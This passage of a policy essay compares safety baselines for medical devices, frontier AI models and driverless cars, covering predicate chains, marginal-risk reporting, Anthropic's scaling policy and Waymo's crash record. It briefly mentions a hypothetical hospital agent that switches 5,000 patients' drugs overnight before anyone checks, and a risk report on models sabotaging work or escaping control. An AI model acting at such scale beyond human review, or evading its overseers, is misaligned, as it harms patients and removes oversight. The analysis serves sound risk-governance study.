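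A device cleared on the basis of a predicate can later serve as a predicate itself, so clearances can form long chains. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traces the DePuy ASR XL hip back through about 95 earlier devices over about five decades. Those devices included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed. The FDA cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial, and the manufacturer recalled it in 2010.

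A company's recall of a predicate doesn't by itself prevent other companies from relying on it. Kadakia and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, studied 510(k) devices that were later subject to a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind. Of the 127 devices whose predicates they could identify, 56 had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Compared with matched controls, devices with such a predicate were about six times as likely to face a Class I recall themselves. A recalled predicate is clearly a warning sign, though this doesn't prove that the defects passed from one device to the next, since some types of device are more dangerous than others.

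The FDA's list of AI-enabled devices passed 1,200 entries in 2025, and the great majority had come through 510(k). Muehlematter, Bluethgen and Vokinger (2023) mapped the predicates of AI devices and found that more than a third of the devices had started from a predicate without AI. An image-analysis program can have the same intended use as conventional software and still fail in different ways, for example on scans from hospital equipment that was not represented in its training data.

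Congress has removed one possible source of drift. Since December 2022, companies have been able to agree on a plan with the FDA for later changes to a device, which suits AI models that developers expect to retrain. Only the version from before those changes can serve as a predicate, so a competitor can't compare its product with a retrained model that the FDA never reviewed.

### The "safe reference model" in the EU code

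The EU's voluntary code for the most capable general-purpose models has its own version of the predicate. The comparison, set out in Appendix 2 of the text that the Future of Life Institute republishes, applies to one "systemic risk" at a time. The code names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A company that signs the code may treat a model as a "safe reference model" for one of them on three conditions:

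- The model was on the market before the code's publication in July 2025, or it has completed the code's full process of risk assessment and mitigation. In the latter case the company must have found the risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office must have received its report on the model.
- The company knows enough about the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The code takes this for granted for the company's own models. It does the same for another developer's model only if the company has everything it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters.
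- The company has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risks are unacceptable.

A new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if it meets three further conditions:

- After working through the possible risks, the company foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general ability and of abilities specific to the risk. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
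- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that it could expect to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the risk has risen.

The company must also leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement error and missing information, although the code doesn't specify how wide. In return, it can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires and leave out or shorten parts of its own assessment. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

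The condition about market date resembles the concession Congress made to older medical devices in 1976. The chairs of the drafting group named OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models then on the EU market, and both meet that condition without any assessment under the code. Only the third condition, about other grounds for concern, would stop a company from relying on a dangerous old model of its own.

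The code nonetheless avoids some of the trouble with 510(k). A new model can't be noticeably more capable than its reference, so the exemption mostly helps smaller or cheaper versions of existing models, and a developer's next flagship will rarely qualify. Read literally, the code also seems to rule out long chains of comparisons. A model released after July 2025 can become a reference only by completing the full process, which a model that used the exemption has not done. A third model would have to be compared with the original reference, so small increases in risk can't accumulate from one model to the next. The code doesn't allow trade-offs between risks either. A model that is safer than its reference on cyberattacks but more dangerous on biological weapons can use the exemption for cyberattacks only.

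Its main weakness is probably that it covers only known differences, and a company that tests less will know of fewer. Quick benchmarks are also better at measuring what a model can do than what it tends to do. A cheaper version of the hospital's agent could match the original on every benchmark and still contain a new shared fault.

### When no earlier system did the same thing

After the hospital approves it, a general-purpose agent can also gain abilities that its predecessor lacked. Suppose the hospital connects the renewal agent to its suppliers' ordering systems. The agent detects that a blood pressure drug is running out, orders a substitute, and switches 5,000 patients to it overnight. The older software could only renew a prescription or refuse. Pharmacists did substitute drugs, so the hospital could compare the agent with a human for a single patient, but no person or program there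 had ever switched 5,000 patients in one night.

The hospital could split the job into parts and compare each part with its own predecessor. STRMTG allows a company to use different reference systems for different subsystems, but it asks for particular care where the subsystems meet, and it doesn't accept that a system is safe just because its parts are. The agent might order stock as reliably as a purchasing clerk and choose substitutes as well as a pharmacist, but nearly all of the new danger comes from doing both for thousands of patients before anyone checks.

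Alternatively, the hospital could compare having the new function with not having it. The function caused no deaths before it existed, so any risk it carries is an increase, and the strictest reading of GAME would forbid it. On the looser reading, the agent could offset the new risk by making fewer errors in ordinary renewals, which might be unrelated to the new function.

Regulators who rely on comparisons tend to give them up when no comparable system exists. The French rules for driverless road transport, explained in STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025), normally require the reference to be another automated road system with two years of good service, so an operator can't simply compare a driverless shuttle with a bus and its driver. If no such system exists, the operator may carry out a dedicated safety study. Engineers list every hazard and look for a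 proven standard from another field that covers it, such as a railway standard for fire protection. For the remaining hazards, they set explicit targets based on the accident records of other kinds of transport, and add a margin because the technology is new and the public is sensitive to its failures.

The other two systems also have cases where a comparison isn't enough. Under the EU code, a materially different route to harm rules out the exemption, so the full assessment applies. In the United States, a company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device and no predicate can use the FDA's "De Novo" route, which requires evidence that the device itself is reasonably safe and effective. IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the image, took this route in 2018 with a study of 900 patients. It then became a predicate for later products. A comparison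 can therefore save work for later products, but somebody has to judge the first of its kind by other means.

Somebody also has to notice when a system has changed enough to need a new judgement. Under a European Union (2013) regulation on railway risk, the company that proposes a change that affects safety must decide whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible failure, the novelty and complexity of the change, how hard it would be to monitor or reverse, and any recent changes that seemed too minor to count. Connecting the agent to the ordering systems would be significant on most of these criteria. But there may often be no such change to assess, because a general-purpose agent can start doing something new in response to a differently worded request, with the same software and permissions. The hospital could prevent this by limiting the agent to tasks that have a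 predecessor, but it would then lose much of the benefit of a general-purpose agent.

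## No more risk than other AI models already pose

Marginal risk became a common standard in AI through a dispute about open models, whose parameters (or weights) anyone can download. Critics feared that these models would help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. In response, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) argued that a model's dangerous advice matters less if a web search turns up the same advice. The paper proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the risk they add beyond closed models or older technologies such as web search.

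Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add. An analyst names the threat, then describes the risk without open models and the existing defences. The analyst next gathers evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily defenders could cope with it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The team applied these steps to earlier studies of misuse and found the research insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and bioweapons.

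Some developers of open models now use this idea to decide how much testing a release needs. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and the developer Z.AI set out one such scheme in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). Under this scheme, an open model well below the best closed models needs only light checks, while one that exceeds them needs the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

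### Two baselines under one name

Comparing a new model with web search is very different from comparing it with closed AI models, and *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) gives the two kinds of comparison separate names. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found that developers were inconsistent about which baseline they meant.

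For example, suppose a group trying to make a weapon has a 1% chance of success without modern AI, 3% with the best model on the market, and 3.3% with a new model. The new model more than triples the group's chances relative to a pre-AI baseline, but raises them by a tenth relative to a post-AI baseline. A company could truthfully publish either figure as the model's marginal risk.

### A measured comparison with a world without AI

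Researchers can test a pre-AI comparison by experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week trial in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI models blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

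Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, but this fell just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

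That interval runs from a quarter fewer successes to more than two and a half times as many. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect of mid-2025 models on novices, but it can't establish whether the effect was zero or moderate. Newer models may help more, and trained biologists may benefit more from using them. Causing a disaster would also take more than success in a laboratory.

Such trials will probably become harder to run. Hong and colleagues had to block AI models on both the participants' laptops and the network, and four people in the internet-only group still reported occasionally using AI for study help. As developers build AI into search engines and ordinary software, fewer people will be able to work for weeks without using it.

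### The case for comparing with competitors

Suppose five companies sell models that are equally good at helping with cyberattacks, and none of the models has filters. A sixth company delays its equally capable model for a year to build some. Attackers whom the sixth model refuses can use one of the other five, so the filters prevent very few attacks, while the company's honest customers wait a year. For this kind of misuse, a post-AI baseline correctly measures what the sixth company's own filters would achieve.

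The EU's voluntary code applies this reasoning to theft. Its Commitment 6 requires companies to protect a model's parameters from thieves, but exempts any model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download. A thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model. This test is much simpler than the code's conditions for a "safe reference model", and it covers only security. It is hard to apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at one dangerous task, such as a small model trained specifically on biology.

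The other argument for a post-AI baseline is that if one careful company pauses until its models are safe enough, its competitors may carry on. The companies with the weakest protections would then set the pace of AI development, and the careful one would lose much of its influence over the rest of the industry, as well as its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic relies on this argument in its current policy.

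The race argument is weaker than the one about filters because it depends on guesses about how others will behave. A pause might persuade governments that the danger is real, or competitors might ignore it. A careful company that stays in the lead might raise standards, or it might mostly make everyone else hurry. Nobody has measured these effects, and the company making the judgement earns money if it decides to continue.

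### What companies have written into their policies

As of October 2025, 13 organisations had published frameworks for managing the severe risks of their models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a review from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), found that at least six of the 13 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

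| Company | Clause in its framework at the time of the review |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | May adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a highly capable model without comparable ones |
| Anthropic | Might lower its safeguards if another developer passes, or is about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent measures |
| Google DeepMind | May adjust its security levels for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security |
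| Meta | Treats a model as critically risky only if a threat "would not occur without this particular model" |
| Microsoft | Considers what a model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

OpenAI attaches the most conditions. It must rigorously confirm what the competitor has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Meta's clause, taken literally, has the odd consequence that if two models would each enable the same attack, neither would count as critically risky, because the attack could still occur with the other.

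To use a competitor clause properly, a company has to establish that the other model is as dangerous as its own and has weaker safeguards, and that relaxing its own safeguards would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can do this reliably. Judging another company's model from public documents is harder than judging one's own, and even that can be difficult. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model had passed the relevant threshold, and it added the stronger protections without waiting to find out.

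Safeguards can also fail without outsiders knowing. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A competitor comparing its own filters with Anthropic's during those months would have had no reliable way to find this out.

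Even with perfect information, the case of the sixth company depends on three conditions that Williams and colleagues identify. The attacker must know that the unprotected model exists, must be able to switch to it easily, and must gain nothing by using both models. They think the first two conditions are questionable and the third is unlikely to hold. A well-known model whose filters are removed may reach people who had never heard of the more dangerous alternative, and two models with different strengths may together help with a plan that neither could support alone.

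### Anthropic's move from its own risk to everyone's

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its framework for catastrophic risks, has changed its reference point since 2023. The first version committed the company to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It allowed an exception for competitors' behaviour only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this exception with the much broader clause in the table above. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause.

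Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July and was still listed as the current version in December (Anthropic, 2026). According to the policy, earlier versions aimed to reduce the absolute risk from Anthropic's own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. Anthropic now holds that society should care about the combined risk from all developers, which one company can't control. The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For example, protection against theft by the most capable states' hackers is now mainly an industry-wide recommendation.

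Anthropic considers marginal risk but still assesses absolute risk. It must publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and each report must analyse the absolute risk that remains from every threat after safeguards. The company also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk competitors' models already pose.

If Anthropic finds that the absolute risk from the industry is high and justifies going ahead partly on the basis of marginal risk, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how much weight it gave the comparison, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can approve the report by themselves. If marginal risk plays "a major role" in the decision,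 the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, must both approve it.

Anthropic keeps part of its old commitment, but only under certain conditions. These concern models able to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match such a model, it will delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their efforts, delaying if necessary. Perhaps the most likely situation is that several companies are close together and some of them are careless. The policy doesn't require a delay in that case, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

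GovAI researchers Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that their first reaction to the change was rather negative, because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They came to see it more favourably because the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent, and because they prefer honesty about constraints to commitments that a company won't follow in practice. They also relay one of Anthropic's arguments, that the old rule gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger a pause. But they expect a report of high risk to alarm the public much less than a pause would. Anthropic must admit high absolute risk, which gives outsiders information they would otherwise lack, but it does not have to stop.

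A footnote in the policy also contains a pre-AI baseline. It applies to the threshold for models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons. A model meets this threshold if a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. "Otherwise" here means, for example, in a world with access only to the best AI models of 2023. A competitor's release in 2026 therefore can't make Anthropic's next model look less dangerous on this measure. The policy gives no such date for its threshold on weapons that already exist, so a competitor's release could have that effect there.

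Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is the latest under the policy. On the danger that a model might sabotage Anthropic's work or escape its control, the company bases its argument mainly on its own models. It claims, among other things, that they are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly and that the expected harm from their known faults is low. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) notes that the company assesses both absolute and marginal risk and rates this danger as low overall. Mowshowitz welcomes both measures but finds several of the supporting arguments weak. He also points out that the Trust can request an outside review but had not done so.

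### How small increases add up

The drift that critics fear is a matter of compound growth. Suppose that each new model is 10% riskier than the one before, and that every developer treats 10% as a minor increase. After ten releases the risk is

1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6

times what it was at the start. Every developer could honestly report a small marginal risk, because each used the previous model as its baseline. A developer that compared the tenth model with the starting point would have to report an increase of about 160%.

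If the hospital's agent went through the same series, the deaths it causes would rise from 3 a year to 3.99 after three new versions and 4.39 after four. The fourth new version would be more dangerous than the hospital staff, who cause 4 deaths a year. The tenth would cause about 7.8.

Making each step smaller doesn't solve the problem. Twenty releases that each add 4.9% reach the same 2.6, and each looks safer than a 10% step. The rule also sets no limit on speed. If ten companies each release one model a year, and each allows itself 10% more risk than the most dangerous model on the market, they could take all ten 10% steps in a single year.

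No one could reliably detect the individual steps either. If 6.6% of novices complete a laboratory task with the old model, a 10% increase would bring the figure to about 7.3%. A trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to detect that difference by the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection). The trial by Hong and colleagues had about 76 in each group, and its interval extends to 2.62, which is consistent with all ten steps combined.

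These calculations show what a post-AI baseline permits if nothing else limits the risk. Actual risk may not rise with every release, because better safeguards could make a more capable model safer than the one before it. Alaga and Chen warn only that each model could look safe by itself while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. Tse and colleagues share this worry about open models and want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. The problem is worse for open models because nobody can withdraw one if the combined risk turns out to be too high.

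### The hospital agent against its rival

The agent passes this test, with 3 deaths a year against the rival's 3.5. But the comparison is only useful if the hospital would otherwise buy the rival's agent. If it would otherwise keep the older software, with 2.5 deaths a year, buying the new agent means 0.5 more deaths a year.

Suppose a second hospital of the same size already uses the rival's agent. While the first hospital keeps the older software, the two together have 2.5 + 3.5 = 6 deaths a year. If the first hospital switches to the new agent, the total rises to 3 + 3.5 = 6.5, even though the new agent is safer than the one already on sale.

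Another dangerous model may add few attacks, because a determined attacker can already use existing ones. Accidents are different because patients are exposed to whichever system their hospital uses, so more patients are at risk when more hospitals use unsafe systems. Williams and colleagues make the same point about chatbots that give bad health advice or assist suicide attempts, where harm grows with the number of users. They think the argument is even less likely to apply to loss of control over AI systems. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control and their failures are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 2%.

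The comparison also omits how the deaths occur. If ordinary errors account for all of the rival's 3.5 deaths, the new agent introduces the possibility of a single fault that kills 1,000 patients.

### Objections and possible repairs

Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. The analogy is good for accidents but less convincing for misuse, because an airline's maintenance protects its own passengers whatever other airlines do, while one developer's filters can't protect the public from an attacker who uses another developer's model.

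The harder objection is that every company can argue at once that its own model adds little risk. If three companies offer equally dangerous models without safeguards, withdrawing any one model changes almost nothing, because attackers can use the other two. Each company can truthfully report a marginal risk near zero, although the three together are responsible for all of the harm. The sum of their marginal risks is also near zero, so even complete and honest reporting of marginal risk would miss the danger.

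Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who was exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease, so each mine operator could claim that the worker would have fallen ill anyway. Some legal systems still hold every operator liable, and an AI company that weakened a safeguard because a competitor had none might also be held liable. Its legal position could be especially weak if it had first adopted the safeguard because it recognised the risk.

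Defenders can accept all this and still deny that one company should act alone, arguing that if the harm depends on what everyone does, the remedy is a rule for everyone. Anthropic holds that outside bodies should ideally decide which developers must make a safety case and whether it is good enough. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Amodei, still called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposed laws that would control its pace. This position is consistent, and it makes lobbying for such laws part of the justification for continuing. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less to get regulation than its own reasoning required.

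Developers could fix part of the method without legislation. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers name the baseline they use, publish more about the factors that affect risk, and prepare to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Developers could also report each model's risk against two baselines. Comparing it with the best models now available would show what withholding the model would achieve, and comparing it with a fixed date such as 2023 would show how far the risk had risen in total.

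A fixed date also has drawbacks. After several years, a comparison with 2023 would mix the effects of AI with those of other changes, such as cheaper laboratory equipment or better screening of DNA orders. A company would also get no credit for the fact that other dangerous models will remain available whatever it does. These are reasons to report the second figure alongside the first rather than alone, but the second figure is still needed to show the drift.

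Reporting the total rise in risk still doesn't limit it. If regulators allowed a rise of at most 50% above the 2023 level, the fourth release in the series of 10% steps would pass, with a total rise of 46%. The fifth would bring the rise to 61% and fail, although its developer had raised the risk by the same 10% as the others. Regulators would have to base the 50% limit on a judgement about how much risk people should bear, which no comparison between AI models can provide.

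## At least as safe as a human

Many regulators decide how much harm from a machine is acceptable by comparing it with the harm people already live with from other people on the roads and at work. They have developed this human-performance baseline furthest for driverless cars, probably because governments have counted road deaths and estimated miles driven for decades.

### Positive risk balance

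The requirement of a positive risk balance goes back to the 2017 report of Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving. It means that an automated car must cause less harm overall than human drivers. According to a summary by iMOVE, an Australian transport research centre, the commission also considered automated driving "an ethical imperative" if it causes fewer accidents than human drivers do, which implies that holding back a safer car would be wrong.

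The commission also set limits that don't depend on the total. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, mention its rule that a car may not choose victims by their personal characteristics when a crash is unavoidable. They add that the car industry usually emphasizes the risk balance over the rest.

Developers normally state the risk balance in deaths per mile. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) recommends also counting injuries, using human crash rates from the same driving conditions, and checking whether the car shifts risk onto people such as pedestrians. If the conditions don't match, a robotaxi that works only on dry city streets could be judged safer than human drivers just because the national average includes icy rural roads. The paper also mentions stricter targets, such as being safer than unimpaired drivers or never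 being at fault in a crash.

### Average drivers and careful ones

The average driver is a fairly low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, cites figures in which 41% of fatal crashes in the United States involved alcohol. Leaving out those crashes would cut the death rate by roughly 40% while removing few of the miles driven. A car 20% safer than average could therefore be considerably more dangerous than a sober driver.

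The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses a stricter comparison. It requires ministers to write safety principles with two aims, which the government sets out in its June consultation, *Automated vehicles* (2026). Driverless vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and the roads should be safer with them than without them. Driverless cars could meet the first aim but not the second if they mainly replaced bus journeys, which are much safer than car journeys.

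Choosing which driver to use as the reference point took several years. The Law Commissions, which advise on law reform, proposed three options: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Everyone who responded wanted driverless cars to be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed beyond that, so the Commissions recommended leaving the choice to ministers. When a previous government proposed "competent and careful", 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some opponents wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the cars could meet this one.

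The 2026 draft sets the standard at that of a careful and competent driver. The government considered a higher standard but found that nobody had defined one or a way to measure it. When asked what better driving would look like, respondents mostly listed behaviour they also expected of a careful driver. The government also feared that a stricter rule would add to the requirements of a planned United Nations regulation, slow approvals, and so delay the safety benefits.

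Some respondents suggested a numerical target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. The government rejected this because British trials are too small to show whether a car has met such a target. Some local crash records are also unreliable, and collision figures are available only after the cars are on the road. The draft instead lists ten principles, most of them about behaviour, such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards and responding safely to the emergency services. Where officials do compare a car with human drivers, the data must come from comparable places and represent unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding drivers.

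The government assumes that cars which behave like careful drivers will crash as rarely as careful drivers. Driving examiners assume the same about people, which seems reasonable. The assumption is riskier for a car, which could perform every manoeuvre in the test correctly and still have a fault that no human driver has, perhaps one that the whole fleet shares.

The planned UN regulation on automated driving sets nearly the same standard, requiring automated cars to be no less safe than a competent, careful human driver. The UK government expected it to come into force in early 2027 if countries adopted it. UN Regulation 157, from 2021, already uses a model of a careful driver to judge cars that keep themselves in lane. According to *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024), engineers simulate a skilled and attentive driver in three types of traffic scenario. If the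 simulated driver avoids the collision, the regulation treats it as preventable, and the automated car must avoid it too. The driver model came from the Japanese delegation, according to Cieslik and colleagues.

Whether an automated car counts as at least as safe as a human can depend on which driver is simulated. In a simplified example with invented figures, a car is travelling at 60 km/h (16.7 metres per second) when an obstacle appears 35 metres ahead. A driver who reacts in 0.75 seconds travels 12.5 metres before braking and another 18.5 metres while braking hard, and stops after 31 metres. A distracted driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react needs 43.5 metres and hits the obstacle. An automated car that also hits the obstacle has failed if it is compared with the attentive driver, but has done no worse than a human if it is compared with the distracted one.

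### How many miles without a death

Whichever driver regulators choose as the reference point, they need evidence that the car is at least as safe. Kalra and Paddock calculated how much driving it would take to show this from the car's record alone.

Let *F* be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is then (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that a car's death rate is no higher than the human rate, the car must drive so far without a death that a car exactly as dangerous as a human would have had only a 5% chance of doing the same:

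(1 − *F*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *F*)

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so the death rate per mile, *F*, was 0.0000000109, and the number of miles required, *n*, is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

The requirement of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. With one death, it rises to about 435 million miles. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of being involved in at least one death during the first 275 million miles.

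Showing that a car is better than a human takes much longer. If *h* is the human death rate and *a* is the car's, the distance is

*n* = *a* × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (*h* − *a*))²

The 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence, and the 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show it. One that is 5% safer would need 215 billion, because halving the gap roughly quadruples the distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a 20% reduction in reported injuries would take only about 161 million miles to show. All of these figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treat the human rate as fixed, when it fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, mostly because of better vehicles.

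The calculation leaves out everything engineers know about a car except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list in December 2025, objected that nobody would develop a car without taking many precautions first. It is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to the engineers' existing confidence. Suppose they are 90% sure that a car has a fifth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10% chance that it has twice the human rate. After 50 million miles without a death, the chance that they have the dangerous car falls from 10% to 4%. If they had started out only 50% sure that the car was the safer one, the chance that it was dangerous would still be 27%. Regulators can therefore accept far fewer than 275 million miles if they have good reason to trust the engineers' earlier evidence.

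### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, far more than any developer's cars had when Kalra and Paddock wrote. Waymo calculates that its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles over that distance, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, which is 82% lower, or 841 fewer crashes.

Waymo built the human figure from police crash reports and official mileage data for the counties where it operates, keeping only passenger vehicles on roads other than freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counted a collision between two human drivers once for each car, since both contributed to the mileage. It then raised the human injury figure, because American regulators estimate that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes. Without this last correction, the human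 rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so Waymo's cars would still have fewer injury crashes, but by a smaller margin.

Waymo's total mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but this doesn't show that its cars match humans on deaths, because their calculation assumes no deaths, whoever is at fault. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a turning Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died in hospital, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths. But it reports 95% fewer crashes that cause serious injury or death, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. This makes a large increase in deaths unlikely, although the figure combines deaths with serious injuries.

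An outside study found a similar result on injuries. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), published by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, covers about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept those serious enough that a person would normally have called the police. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The result varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for other robotaxi companies because they don't publish their mileage.

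The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo's cars didn't use freeways during the study period, although freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. The cars also often drive empty, so a crash injures fewer people. Waymo replied to the second point that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment were also 82% less common.

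Waymo compares its cars with the average driver because nobody knows how many miles careful drivers cover. The 82% reduction in injury crashes therefore doesn't directly show whether its cars meet the UK or UN standard. But the margin is large enough to be reassuring. If careful drivers have half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's cars still have 64% fewer than careful drivers. To beat Waymo's cars, careful drivers would need to have less than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes per mile.

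A crash comparison leaves out some dangerous driving. In October 2025, a Waymo took a wrong route onto a freeway that it wasn't qualified to use, and stopped in a traffic lane. A car that swerved around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison would leave out this crash because it includes only crashes in which something hits the company's car. Understanding AI reviewed 78 serious crashes involving Waymos from August 2025 to March 2026 and found that other drivers caused most of them. When Waymo's cars did make mistakes, they were mostly too cautious or stopped in the wrong place. Despite this caution, other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars, according to the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*.

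On 11 November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept operating on city streets. The company says nobody crashed or got hurt, so these incidents would not change its injury statistics. A regulator who compared injury rates would therefore have had no reason to act, but one who expected the cars to behave like a careful and competent driver would have had a good reason, because such a driver doesn't try to get past a police roadblock.

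### Deploying at a slight advantage

If the standard is the average driver, a car that is only slightly safer already passes. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) argues that regulators should not wait for much more than that, and compares two imagined futures for the United States:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
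| Safety at the start | 10% safer than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-introduction scenario, the cars keep improving and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all 500 scenarios that RAND's researchers ran, and in the near term in most of them.

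The numbers come from a simple model, which *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes as a tool for exploring assumptions. Users enter how fast travel grows, how safe ordinary cars become, how quickly people switch to automated cars, and how safe automated cars are at first and later. The model then calculates yearly deaths with and without automated cars. It does not predict how quickly automated cars will improve.

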